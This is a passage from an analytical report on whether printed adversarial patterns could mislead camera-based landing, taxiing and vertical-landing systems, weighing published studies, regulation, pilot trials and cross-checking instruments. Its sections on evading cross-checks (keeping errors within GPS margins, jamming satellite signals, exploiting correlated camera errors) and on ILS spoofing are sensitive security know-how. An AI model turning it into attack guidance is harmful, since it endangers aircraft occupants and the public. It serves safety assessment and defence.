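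The effects last longest when the attacker can react. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, simulated a vehicle with a screen on its back that drives ahead of a self-driving car, tracks how the car responds and changes the pattern on the screen to correct the car's course. It led the car to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes (87 per cent), and the researchers also tested the method on a small physical car. Nobody can adjust a painted marking this way during an approach, so the success rate has little bearing on painted markings.

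Fixed patches can still cause an error that builds up over many frames. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an experiment by Nemcovsky and colleagues on visual odometry, which works out how far a vehicle has travelled by comparing successive images. Patches at fixed positions badly distorted the computed distance, in simulation and in the real world. In visual odometry, every small error adds to the total, whereas Daedalean's system works out the position afresh from each image, so an old error fades once the readings are correct again.

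### No such test for a landing aircraft

Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop test of a physical attack on a landing aircraft, even in simulation. The closest work is a simulation by Shoouri and colleagues, but a search program produced the errors that steered their aircraft, not a pattern in front of a camera.

Most of the equipment for a proper test exists. Shoouri and colleagues' simulator supplies camera images to the landing software and moves the aircraft according to its commands. A researcher could add a marking to the simulated runway, reproduce the camera's resolution and the foreshortening, and fly several hundred approaches at different speeds and in different light. The researcher could then measure how far the aircraft strayed, how long each false reading lasted and whether the system raised an alert, and compare the results with the same approaches flown without the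 marking.

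## Taxiing and vertical landing, where the camera is close

From one nautical mile away, a ten-metre square at the runway threshold covers about 13 by 0.7 pixels in the image from Daedalean's camera. A marking one metre square covers about 115 by 17 pixels when the same camera is 3 metres above a taxiway and the marking is 20 metres ahead, and about 77 by 77 when the aircraft is hovering 30 metres directly above it. The marking has a hundredth of the larger square's area, but in both cases it fills at least 200 times as many pixels.

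| | Final approach | Taxiing | Vertical landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat marking | 10 m square, 1 nautical mile ahead | 1 m square, 20 m ahead | 1 m square, 30 m below |
| Size in the camera image | 13 × 0.7 pixels | 115 × 17 pixels | 77 × 77 pixels |
| Angle between line of sight and ground | 3° | 8.5° | 90° |
| Contrast left in 4 km visibility | 16% | 98% | 97% |
| Typical speed | 36 m/s | 5 m/s | 1 to 2 m/s |
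| Time left | 51 s to the threshold | 3 s until the marking leaves the picture | 15 to 30 s to touchdown |

Haze no longer protects the aircraft at these distances. Foreshortening is weaker on a taxiway and disappears for a camera looking straight down. Motion blur increases during taxiing because nearby ground moves quickly through the image, but the marking also appears larger. At 5 metres per second, a 5-millisecond exposure blurs a marking 5 metres ahead by about seven pixels, while the marking itself is more than 200 pixels tall.

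The engineers' argument about size still partly holds, because networks usually process a much smaller image than the camera takes. If a network receives a 640-pixel-square image covering 90 degrees, a sheet 30 metres below the camera would need to be 3 metres wide to show the 1,000 blocks of colour that Bagley and colleagues' patches needed. A sheet that size is still easy to print, but the equivalent marking for a runway approach was 26 metres wide and 660 metres long.

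### How TaxiNet steers

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network, estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline using pictures from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. One version has 24 layers, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). A simple formula then sets the steering. In *SAVER* (2024), which tested the system with noisy images, it is

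steering angle = −0.74 × distance from centreline − 0.44 × heading error,

with the distance in metres and the angles in degrees.

Under this formula, if the network reports that an aircraft on the centreline is 5 metres to the right, the aircraft steers left and settles 5 metres left of the centreline, where the network reports that it is in the middle. In the vehicle model that Rober and colleagues used for their digital attack, with the heading estimate still correct, the aircraft would pass Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres after about 4 seconds. Leaving a runway whose edge is 10 metres away would require a larger error, such as 15 metres for about 8 seconds.

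A one-metre marking is unlikely to cause that. If the camera is level, the marking leaves the bottom of the picture about 3 seconds after the aircraft comes within 20 metres of it. A 5-metre error lasting 3 seconds moves the aircraft only about 1.5 metres off course before it steers back. An attacker would need a long stripe or a series of markings. Taxiways leave less margin than runways, though, because many taxiways built for airliners are only 15 to 23 metres wide.

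The network's small input also limits the attacker. In one study, TaxiNet received images of 360 by 200 pixels. If its camera had the same field of view as Daedalean's, a one-metre marking 20 metres ahead would be about 10 pixels wide and one or two pixels tall. The version that takes 8 by 16 pixels can't show any detailed pattern, and *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* suggests that small pixel changes may also be less likely to mislead it. Rober and colleagues' digital attack still succeeded at that size, so a small input makes a printed attack harder but doesn't make the network reliable.

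### Ordinary paint, shadows and tyre marks

The best evidence about taxiing comes from tests without an attacker. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) searched for every starting position from which the TaxiNet network would steer a simulated aircraft off the runway. From one of these positions, the network mistook an ordinary side-strip marking for the centreline and followed it off the runway.

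To check that the marking was the cause, the researchers covered it with a patch the colour of the runway, and the aircraft then taxied normally. It also taxied normally from the same position at night, when the marking was too dark to see. When they brightened the marking in the night images, the error in the estimated position grew. An ordinary flat marking can therefore steer an aircraft off a runway, at least in a closed-loop simulation with this prototype.

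But the failure was rare, and a random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find one case. The aircraft started well to the right of the centreline and at an angle to it. An aircraft already following the centreline might never be in a position where that marking matters. An attacker could search more efficiently, as Chakraborty and Bansal did. Their method took about 6.5 hours, and they estimated that simulating every starting position separately would take 67.5 days. Both methods need a copy of the network, or something close to it.

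*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes more than 4,000 simulated daylight runs of the prototype without any unusual markings. The weather varied, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. It had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers gave the steering software the true position instead of the network's estimate, the failures they had found disappeared, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all of them.

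One cause was the aircraft's own shadow. Performance fluctuated on clear afternoons as the shadow moved across the picture, and the fluctuations stopped when the researchers turned shadows off in the simulator. Another cause was an intersection where a second runway interrupted the first one's painted lines. The aircraft typically veered completely off the runway there.

A tyre mark, by contrast, made so little difference that the researchers dropped it from the tests. This supports engineers who say that a stray dark mark won't mislead a taxiing aircraft. It is weaker evidence that a deliberate pattern would fail, because nobody had optimised the mark's shape to cause an error.

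Retraining on more varied simulated images helped a great deal. The best version succeeded in 86 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 per cent. But concentrating on one known weakness could make a network worse overall. One retrained network's success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent after further training with extra pictures of the runway intersection. A developer who trains a network to resist one pattern should retest it on everything else.

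These results come from a prototype that its developers never meant to deploy, and its high failure rate makes it a poor stand-in for a certified product. The results do show which visible features affect this kind of network. *SAVER* reports that random noise can also be a problem. With noisy images, an aircraft that started 5 metres from the centreline was less than 90 per cent likely to get within 1 metre of it after 100 metres of taxiing.

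Two road studies went further and used deliberate patterns, though neither tested them on an aircraft. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) painted shapes on a simulated road to misdirect networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. The method accounts for how many frames show the painted stretch, which is also the main limit on a taxiway attack. *Dirty Road Can Attack* made its patches look like dirt on a road repair so that people would be less likely to question them. Taxiways also have repairs and rubber marks, which somewhat weakens the argument that staff would spot a pattern at once.

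### How an aircraft finds a landing pad

Electric air taxis and many delivery drones land vertically, so they need to find a small area almost directly below them. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) describes a simple system for doing this in a simulator. A YOLOv8 detector, trained on Google Earth images of helipads, draws a box around the pad. A Kalman-filter tracker follows the box from frame to frame, even if something briefly hides the pad. The controller compares the box with a target box in the middle of the image, and moves the aircraft sideways if the detected box is off-centre and down if it is smaller than the target.

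The size of the box is thus used to measure height, much as it was used to measure distance in the *FlyTrap* umbrella tests. If a pattern made the box half as wide and half as tall, the aircraft would behave as if it were twice as high and would descend too far before slowing. A pattern that moved the centre of the box 4 metres along the ground would make the aircraft land about 4 metres from its target. Both effects follow from the geometry, but Rasul and Yoon did not test an attack.

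Each landing started up to 120 metres high and up to 100 metres to one side, and counted as successful if the aircraft ended within 4 metres of the pad's centre horizontally and 3 metres vertically. After repeated retraining, the estimated success rate in clear weather was 87 per cent at noon (95 per cent interval 75 to 95) and 82 per cent at night (70 to 91). The first five networks differed in how much the size and brightness of their training pictures varied, and their results ranged from no successes in ten attempts to ten out of ten. A detector can therefore do badly because the pad's size or brightness differs from what it was trained on.

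Other drones look for a printed marker, such as an ArUco marker, a black-and-white square that encodes a number. Conventional software usually reads these markers, so a pattern computed against a neural network would have no particular effect. But markers are easy to copy, and the software can also make mistakes. In outdoor tests for *GARL* (2023), a drone 5 metres up looked for a marker 75 centimetres wide. The system lost the marker when a branch partly covered it, and also detected a person in a black hoodie as one. From that height, the marker looks as wide as an upright 278-metre board would from one nautical mile, so objects that happen to resemble a marker matter here, though they would look tiny from a distant aircraft.

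*Unadversarial Examples* (2020) did the reverse of an adversarial patch attack: it computed a pattern for a landing pad that helps a network locate the pad, and tested it in simulated drone landings. Another pattern could presumably make the network's estimate worse, but no published trial appears to have printed such a pattern and flown an aircraft over it. The street and car park trials with printed patches, filmed from 40 and 60 metres up, are closer to a vertical landing than to a runway approach, but their targets were cars.

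### What else the landing system uses

A pad landing often relies on more than the detector. DJI's Dock 2 is a box that an inspection drone takes off from and returns to. DJI's *FAQ* says the dock guides the drone with both a positioning marker and RTK, a form of satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. A false marker several metres away should give a position that conflicts with the satellite position, although DJI doesn't explain how the software weighs the two. If the dock is unsuitable for landing, the drone flies to an alternate site, according to the dock's manual (DJI, 2023).

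The manual also lists surfaces that can defeat the drone's downward cameras without any attacker, including plain-coloured or reflective ones and tiles with repeating patterns. The cameras matter most when satellite signals are weak, and if both fail, wind can carry the drone sideways. To exploit this, an attacker would usually have to interfere with the satellite signals as well.

*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) also supports the use of cross-checks. Its attack moved a landing drone about 1 metre away from a marker on a moving vehicle, but it had to alter the camera image and other sensors' readings together. When the attack changed only the image, as a printed pattern would, the drone's monitoring could detect it.

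Some backups share the camera's weaknesses. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) combines pad detection with visual-inertial odometry, which tracks movement using a camera and motion sensors. Of these, only the camera is affected by what lies on the ground, a weakness that Nemcovsky and colleagues exploited with fixed patches.

Ghazanfari and colleagues list ordinary hazards for air taxis' cameras too, among them glass reflections, signs and bright lights around a pad. The defences they review include comparing the camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and adding sensors on the ground. They found no standard test of air taxi vision that combines bad weather, movement and attacks, and they report that FAA and EUROCAE frameworks cover lighting and geometry but not deliberate attacks. (EUROCAE writes European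 aviation equipment standards.)

### Who can reach a pad

Taxiways at airline airports are behind the same fence as the runways and get the same inspections, so the engineers' argument about access still holds there, except against insiders.

Landing pads may be on rooftops, in car parks or beside warehouses, and some drones deliver to private homes. A locked door and a camera can protect a rooftop pad, but the public may be able to walk up to a pad in a car park, and residents control what is on their own lawns. These sites may have no daily inspection and no earlier pilot to report something odd.

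The camera also sees land that the pad's owner doesn't control. With a 90-degree view, at a height of 120 metres it covers an area 240 metres across, and at 30 metres an area 60 metres across. In a town, the higher view could include dozens of roofs and gardens. A pattern on a neighbour's roof would drop out of view as the aircraft descended, but it might trigger a false detection before the aircraft had found the real pad. The engineers' access argument is weakest here, because an attacker might not have to trespass.

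Delivery drones do not always land in the customer's garden. Amazon's MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres) and then flies back to its base, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A pattern in the garden could at most affect the drone while it hovers, because its landing pad is on company ground. In an emergency, the MK30 scans its surroundings for a clear place to land and has to judge an unfamiliar surface, but an attacker would have little chance of predicting where.

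### Time to stop or climb away

Slow movement gives a pattern more time to affect the vision system. A descent from 30 metres at 1 metre per second takes 30 seconds, and the pattern stays in view for nearly all of it. At six frames a second, the camera captures almost 180 face-on images. But the pattern's apparent size grows tenfold between 30 metres and 3, so a pattern that depends on one size would work for only part of the descent.

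Slow movement also makes recovery easier. A taxiing aircraft at 5 metres per second, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, stops in 2.5 seconds and about 6 metres. A drone descending at 2 metres per second can stop within about a metre at the same deceleration. The landing aircraft at 70 knots can't stop in the air. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025), a test drone hovers and searches if its marker disappears during the descent. This is a reasonable response to an attack that hides the pad, but the battery limits how long the drone can hover.

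Stopping helps only if somebody or something notices the error. During taxiing, a pilot will probably do this for some years. Boeing (2025) tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, and expects pilots to monitor the aircraft constantly, as they do with an autopilot in flight. It describes the system's inputs only as sensors and "advanced systems", so it is unclear how much would depend on a camera. Tests on an airliner may follow. On an aircraft without a pilot on board, software has to flag the error. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) treats camera-based centreline tracking as safety-critical for such aircraft and presents a way to monitor it during operation.

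### Leaving the taxiway and falling from hover

Most low-speed taxiway excursions end with the aircraft stuck in the grass. They are serious when the aircraft hits another one or strays onto an active runway. Boeing notes that ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10 per cent of deaths in commercial aircraft accidents.

An aircraft that loses lift in a hover has almost no time to recover. A fall from 30 metres takes about 2.5 seconds and ends at nearly 90 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. In June 2019 an uncrewed prototype air taxi built by Aurora Flight Sciences fell onto a runway at Manassas, Virginia, during an automatic landing, but nobody was hurt. Vibration had triggered the system that senses contact with the ground, and the autopilot slowed all eight lift motors, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

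Two Amazon drones fell within minutes of each other in December 2024 after cutting power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 metres), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). DroneDJ (2025) reported that a software change had made their lidar more sensitive, and that rain then caused it to falsely indicate that the drones were on the ground. The final accident report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING, so what triggered the false altitude readings is less certain than the readings themselves.

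Neither case involved a camera or an attacker. They show that an error about height can have severe consequences, but a printed pattern could cause the same fall only if the camera's estimate helped decide when to stop the motors. In Aurora's prototype, the landing logic based that decision on contact switches and a sudden jolt, and a pattern on the ground can't produce either. Designers can prevent a pattern from causing this kind of fall by requiring a sensor other than the camera to confirm touchdown. The prototype carried a radar altimeter, but its landing logic did not use it on that flight.

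A pattern is more likely to make an aircraft land beside its pad, with the motors still running. A small drone landing in an empty yard may break a propeller, but an air taxi that lands 4 metres off on a rooftop could end up partly over the edge.

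## Engineers' reasons for calling the attacks impractical, and the replies

Besides raising optical objections, aviation engineers who doubt that a printed pattern could endanger an aircraft can argue that security rules already cover such attacks, that the crew would notice, that other instruments' readings would conflict with the camera's, and that attackers have easier options. Published versions of these arguments mostly concern radio signals and computer break-ins. Applying them, and several of the researchers' replies, to a pattern on the ground takes some inference.

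### What regulators and manufacturers have published

Surveys provide the closest thing to a general statement of the engineers' view. *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), by Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, cites surveys in which pilots and other aviation professionals disagreed about whether attackers could create unsafe conditions in flight. The more prominent view was that aviation's safety systems and culture already deal with such attacks. Boeing similarly dismissed research from the US Department of Homeland Security suggesting that someone could hack into a 757 remotely, and said it was confident in the security of its aircraft.

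Neither example concerns cameras. The most direct published doubt about printed patterns comes from a summary of the desert trial by CSET, a policy research centre.

Some of the industry's own security engineers are more worried than the surveys suggest. The main example is the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). The committee behind it had a chairman from GE Aerospace and a vice-chairman from Boeing, and people from Honeywell and Northrop Grumman helped write the paper. They complained that SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, the groups drafting AI standards for aviation, were addressing accidental errors but not attacks. They wanted the first edition of the standard to cover both, and warned that regulators might otherwise be unable to approve AI systems at all. The two groups may have addressed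 attacks since then, which is worth checking when judging a newer system.

The paper supports the researchers less than it may seem to, because it doesn't mention printed patterns. Its examples are tampering with training data, copying a network to study it, and creating conditions in which the aircraft never runs the network.

Official research on landing systems has mostly left attacks for later. The two EASA and Daedalean reports cover how to show that a network will perform as well on new images as it did in development, and how to fit it into a safety assessment. Cima and colleagues do not list protection against attack among the main topics of either project. In the FAA report on the landing prototype, Balduzzi and colleagues say that "a full process" would also study the network's sensitivity to small perturbations. They include robustness among the things a developer would have to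 demonstrate for approval, but did not test it. The process they describe might still not cover a patch, because a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount.

In their July 2026 study for the FAA, Paul and colleagues assume that a failure of their runway-alignment system could be catastrophic. They require its training images to cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that could affect the output, which explicitly leaves out attacks. That limit is reasonable for a study of safety methods, but meeting the requirement would not show whether a system can withstand attacks.

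Daedalean's public statements describe what its system can do. According to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), the system lands far more accurately than standard GPS approaches, whose horizontal errors can exceed 5 metres. The difference in accuracy is a selling point for uncrewed helicopters landing in tight spaces, but it also affects how well GPS could expose a false camera reading.

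None of these organisations calls printed patterns impractical. The claim that "aviation engineers have rejected these attacks" needs a source that shows which engineers said so and where.

### Security rules written for electronic interference

Aircraft security rules mainly cover electronics. In 2020 EASA changed its requirements for large aircraft and rotorcraft so that manufacturers must assess threats from "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on board and on the ground. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* explains this change and applies the same approach to neural networks. Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following two industry standards, DO-326A and DO-356A, known in Europe as ED-202A and ED-203A.

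The definition usually quoted from DO-326A covers unauthorised human actions that disrupt or modify information or aircraft system interfaces, but it excludes physical attacks. Paint on a runway is also not an electronic interaction in the ordinary sense, so a manufacturer could argue that a pattern on the ground is outside the standard. A regulator could answer that the exclusion is meant for bombs and cut cables, and that a pattern delivers false information through an aircraft interface, the camera. The manufacturer's reading is closer to the standard's wording, but the regulator's fits its purpose better.

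The Aerospace Industries Association's committee similarly concluded that existing standards may help to secure AI software on the aircraft but are not enough to protect the aircraft completely. An attacker who paints a runway doesn't alter the software, so every file on the aircraft could pass its security checks while the network gives a wrong answer.

EASA's concept paper partly closes this gap. It asks manufacturers to consider "evasion" attacks, in which someone finds small changes to a network's inputs that cause large changes in its outputs, then to document their protection and verify that it works. It also asks them to consider an attacker who learns about a network by feeding it chosen inputs and watching the outputs, as someone with access to an installed landing system might.

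However, the word "small" fits a digital attack better than a patch, and the paper does not specify whether the change is made to the physical scene or to the image after capture. As its title indicates, the guidance stops at Level 2, where a person still supervises the system. It does not yet cover fully autonomous landing, where a false reading would be most dangerous.

European law may settle the question more clearly than the aviation standards do. EASA says the AI rules it proposed in November 2025 respond to a section of the EU's AI Act. That section requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including adversarial examples. The Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft, but aviation rules must take these requirements into account. A draft European standard on AI security, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the model to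 make a mistake", which covers a printed pattern as well as an altered file.

Until such rules are in force, responsibility for a printed pattern is divided roughly as follows. No regulator appears to have assigned this risk to anyone, so the division is inferred from these organisations' general duties.

| Part of the attack | Who has some responsibility | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a runway or taxiway | The airport, through inspections and access control | The time until somebody finds it |
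| Pattern on land outside the fence | The landowner and the police | Nobody has to look for flat markings |
| The network's response | The manufacturer and the regulator that approves the aircraft | Attacks that involve no electronic interaction |
| The decision to land by camera | The pilot or operator | They may not know about the pattern |

The manufacturer is the obvious party to take on the remaining risk, because only it can make the system withstand a pattern wherever the pattern appears. EASA suggests as much by asking that AI systems fail safely even under unforeseen attacks, though it acknowledges that no protective measure for neural networks has been proved effective in all cases.

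A manufacturer can't meet this duty with ordinary safety statistics. Records of broken cameras let it estimate how often cameras break, but it can't estimate how often somebody will attack a runway if its records contain no attacks. Smith and colleagues make the same criticism of aircraft radio systems, whose designers planned for random mechanical, electronic and human failures.

The evidence favours the researchers on this argument, because the rules do not clearly cover printed patterns and the industry's own engineers say the standards are incomplete.

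### What 30 pilots did under attack

Smith and colleagues have the best evidence on whether a crew would notice an attack. They recruited 30 professional pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320, or had been before moving to larger Airbus aircraft. In a simulator, each pilot flew a familiarisation flight and then three flights of about 30 minutes, each with a different simulated radio attack.

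In one attack, a false glide slope guided the aircraft towards a point 2.05 kilometres too far along the runway, leaving it 107 metres too high. Another set off the terrain warning at about 500 feet (150 metres) on final approach. The third made the collision-avoidance system report aircraft that did not exist. When that system detects a likely collision, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilot must follow within seconds.

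| | False glide slope | False terrain alarm | False aircraft nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 26 abandoned the landing, 4 landed by eye | 20 abandoned the landing, 10 landed | 29 followed the system's orders |
| Later response | Most changed to another way of finding the runway | 12 switched the alarm system off | 26 turned the alerts down, 11 of them fully off |
| Said the aircraft was less safe | 19 | 14 | 28 |

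Nobody crashed, and every pilot who abandoned a landing eventually landed or turned off the false alarm. This supports the engineers' argument that trained crews can manage a system that gives false information, even when they don't know why it does.

The false glide slope is the closest of the three to a printed pattern, because it produced steady wrong guidance and no alarm. Pilots who abandoned the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet (283 metres), 1.1 miles from the touchdown point. The researchers had expected them to be below cloud at around 1,000 feet. The instruments had not shown the error, and many pilots said everything had seemed fine until they saw the lights beside the runway.

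The engineers' argument is stronger for a camera system like Daedalean's, which needs daylight and more than 4 kilometres of visibility. If the camera can see the runway, the pilot normally can too.

However, the pilots in this study faced a very large simulated height error, 13 times the error of about 8 metres that was enough to upset the last part of an approach in simulations by Shoouri and colleagues. The runway's guidance lights, called PAPI, can help estimate whether pilots would notice the smaller error. Each of the four lamps looks white from above a certain angle and red from below it. Two white and two red lamps mean the aircraft is on the correct slope. With the usual settings for a 3-degree slope, a third lamp turns red below 2.83 degrees and the fourth below 2.5.

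Suppose the lights are 300 metres past the threshold and a false reading has brought the aircraft 8 metres below the correct path.

| Distance to the threshold | Angle from the lights | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 2.89° | Two red, two white (normal) |
| 1 nautical mile | 2.79° | Three red, one white |
| 0.3 nautical miles | 2.47° | Four red |

The approach-slope lights don't show the error plainly until the aircraft is close in, when a light aircraft at 70 knots is only 15 seconds from the threshold. Small airfields may have no such lights, and a pilot there would have to judge the slope from the shape of the runway.

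Pilots' responses to the terrain alarm suggest how fast they can react. Most pilots who abandoned the landing began to climb before descending another 100 feet (30 metres). An airliner descending at the usual rate of about 700 feet per minute loses that height in less than nine seconds. A light aircraft at 70 knots loses about 16 metres in the same time. A marking 100 metres long becomes ten pixels tall to Daedalean's camera when the aircraft is about 59 metres up, which would leave enough height for a pilot to react that quickly. But these pilots were responding to a loud, familiar alarm. A wrong number from a camera makes no sound, and noticing it could take longer than reacting to it.

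The study has other limits. The pilots had volunteered for research on aviation cyber security, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. But each flew alone on two gaming computers, without the second pilot who would normally check the instruments, and eight said the set-up limited them heavily. The attacks were also designed to disrupt flights, not to cause accidents. Some pilots said a false glide slope ending short of the runway would have been much more dangerous than one ending too far along it.

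Smith and colleagues also cite earlier simulator experiments in which pilots detected most attacks on their navigation systems but missed some. A crew would therefore probably notice an attack in daylight, but this is not guaranteed.

Pilots may become a less reliable safeguard as the systems improve. In a 2026 paper published by ICAO, EASA warned that people may trust AI systems too much or too little. A pilot who has watched the camera guidance work on 500 approaches will probably check it less carefully on the next one. EASA's concept paper asks manufacturers to test whether users can still supervise a system properly. Those tests would be a better basis for relying on pilots than a general appeal to training.

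The researchers' best reply is that a crew's correct response can be what an attacker wants. The false glide slope made 26 of 30 pilots abandon a landing. In the other two attacks, many pilots switched off equipment meant to prevent crashes. A pattern that repeatedly produced false camera guidance could likewise make crews stop using that guidance, perhaps at the small airfields where they have no other landing aid. The evidence favours the engineers on whether attacks could cause accidents with a pilot on board in good visibility, and the researchers on whether attacks could cause disruption.

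### When nobody on board can fly

Nearly all of this evidence is irrelevant to an aircraft without a pilot, because nobody on board can look at the guidance lights, distrust the numbers or decide to land by eye.

The problem could affect passenger aircraft as well as cargo drones. Paul and colleagues suggest that automatic landing could serve as a backup when the pilots are incapacitated, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The pilots, who are the people most likely to notice a false reading, would then be unconscious.

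Paul and colleagues rate a failure of their system as catastrophic whether or not a human can override it. They name the lack of a human supervisor as one of the problems that shaped their work, and they address it by having other software detect a bad output. The flight management system must announce a failure when the readings from three cameras all disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

An alert helps only if a pilot or the aircraft's software acts on it. A pilot would naturally take over the steering. If there is no pilot, the designer must program the response in advance, and there may be little time to carry it out after touchdown.

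The crew argument could still hold in part for an aircraft with a remote pilot, who could compare the camera picture with the runway outline that the software draws over it and order a go-around if they did not match. The remote pilot would need a good video link during the last minute of flight and could not be supervising several other aircraft at the time. Smith and colleagues' results do not show how well this would work, because their pilots sat at the controls and had a view outside.

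The engineers' argument about the crew therefore applies to a system that advises pilots but not to one that replaces them. A manufacturer that removes the pilot has to replace the protection the crew provided with something it can test.

### Instruments that would disagree

The aircraft's other equipment provides the remaining protection. Munro (2023), who works for a security-testing firm, makes this argument about false radio guidance in *Die Hard 2. Or how not to hack airplanes*. Munro points out that pilots can check their height with a radar altimeter and a barometric one, which measures air pressure. An alarm may warn of dangerous descents, and air traffic controllers at many airports watch for aircraft that are too low.

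The same instruments could expose a false camera reading. How well they would do it depends on the size of the error.

| Source of height | Would it expose an error of 8 metres? |
|---|---|
| Barometric altimeter | Not reliably, since US guidance accepts an error of up to 75 feet (23 metres) on the ground |
| Satellite navigation alone | Not reliably, since the Florida tests assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres |
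| Satellite navigation with corrections | Usually, because typical errors are a metre or two |
| Radar altimeter | Usually, if the ground before the runway is flat |
| ILS | Yes, if the runway has one and the aircraft is close |

The last row of the table follows from the sensitivity of the ILS display. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) give full deflection of the vertical needle as 0.7 degrees. If an aircraft were 8 metres too low, the needle would move about 30 per cent of the way to full deflection at one nautical mile from the runway, and 76 per cent at 0.3 nautical miles. But camera guidance is most useful at runways without ILS, where pilots wouldn't have this display to check.

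Almost any of these instruments would reveal a large error. For example, a false runway hundreds of metres from the real one would conflict with even an ordinary GPS position. The argument is weakest for errors of several metres, which are too small for some instruments to detect but large enough to matter near the ground.

Daedalean claims that its camera system is more accurate than GPS, which makes it harder to detect an attack by comparing the two. If designers trust the camera for that reason, the software has to use the camera's position when the two differ by a few metres. An attacker who kept the error within that margin would not trigger the check. Designers could tighten the margin, but then ordinary GPS errors would cause false alarms.

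Adding cameras gives limited protection against a marking on the runway, because all the cameras see it. In Paul and colleagues' system, each of the three cameras has its own network. If a marking shifted every reading by 5 metres in the same direction, the readings would agree and the system would issue no warning. The same would happen if the marking shifted two of the readings equally, because the rule requires all three to disagree. EASA asks designers who duplicate equipment to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. A cracked lens would affect only one camera, but a painted runway would probably cause correlated errors across the cameras, especially if their networks are copies of one another.

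The most important case is the failure of satellite navigation, which is why Daedalean and the FAA studied the camera. Daedalean has already tested much of this case in flight. Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Alex Scerri of Vertical magazine about a 70-nautical-mile flight in a Bell OH-58 helicopter without any satellite signal. The helicopter determined its position from the terrain below and used optical guidance for the landing.

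Without a satellite signal, the radar altimeter or the pilot has to detect an error of several metres. Motion sensors would detect a sudden jump in the computed position, but a slow drift could pass as normal movement. A radar altimeter can't measure sideways position, so there might be no independent check on a pattern that shifted the aircraft to one side.

An attacker could try to cause this situation by jamming satellite navigation. Jamming is easier than faking a position that matches the false camera reading, because it only has to block the correct signal. Operators could respond by refusing to land on the camera alone during jamming, but they would lose the benefit they bought the camera for.

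Engineers have good reason to call attacks that combine a visual pattern with false radio signals impractical. To make GPS or ILS agree with a false camera reading, an attacker would need to send a radio signal that produced the same error as the pattern at every moment. Smith and colleagues note that tampering with several systems greatly increases the cost and the risk of detection. An aircraft with corrected satellite navigation, a radar altimeter and a camera is well protected against an attack that uses only a pattern. The evidence supports the engineers' view for that aircraft, but it supports the researchers' view for an aircraft that has no pilot and has lost its satellite signal.

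### Easier ways to interfere with a landing

Someone who wants to mislead a landing aircraft could attack the radio beams of the instrument landing system (ILS), which airliners already use. ILS signals carry no proof of where they come from, and Sathaye and colleagues showed that commercially available radio equipment can imitate them. The researchers controlled the position of the guidance needle on aviation-grade receivers in real time.

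They then tested a complete attack in a flight simulator. Their software tracked the aircraft's GPS position and adjusted the false signal during the approach to keep the error consistent. The automatic landing system followed the signal, and the simulated aircraft touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres from the correct place. A runway for airliners is typically 45 metres wide, so a sideways error of 50 metres would put the aircraft on the grass. This was a closed-loop test, and nobody appears to have published one for a printed pattern and a landing aircraft.

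Practitioners were interested in the work but somewhat sceptical. CERT-EU's *Wireless attacks on aircraft instrument landing systems* (2019) reports that the researchers had consulted a pilot and a security expert, who both thought a crash unlikely in most cases. ILS faults are a known hazard that pilots train for. CERT-EU, which handles computer security for EU institutions, found it hard to imagine who would go to so much trouble, but thought it a mistake to rule the attack out. It suggested that an attacker might aim to cause disruption rather than a crash, as with the drones that closed Gatwick Airport in December 2018.

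Munro, who is more sceptical, accepts that a false ILS signal is possible, but thinks it would need an expensive and conspicuous antenna just before the runway, and that the real transmitter would have to be off to avoid conflicting alerts. CERT-EU, however, says the transmitter could be on board the aircraft or up to three miles (5 kilometres) from the airport, and that the receiver would lock on to the stronger signal. The laboratory tests on real receivers support CERT-EU's view of the equipment. Munro's point about cross-checks still stands, because the simulator's automatic landing system had no crew to compare the instruments.

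The table compares that attack with a printed pattern.

| | False ILS signal | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Most airliners and large airports | No certified landing system yet |
| Where the attacker works | Up to 5 km from the airport, or on board | On the runway or close to it |
| Equipment | Under $15,000, by Smith and colleagues' estimate | Paint or sheeting for a marking perhaps 100 metres long |
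| Knowledge needed | A published signal format | The target network or a good substitute |
| Adjusts during the approach | Yes | No |
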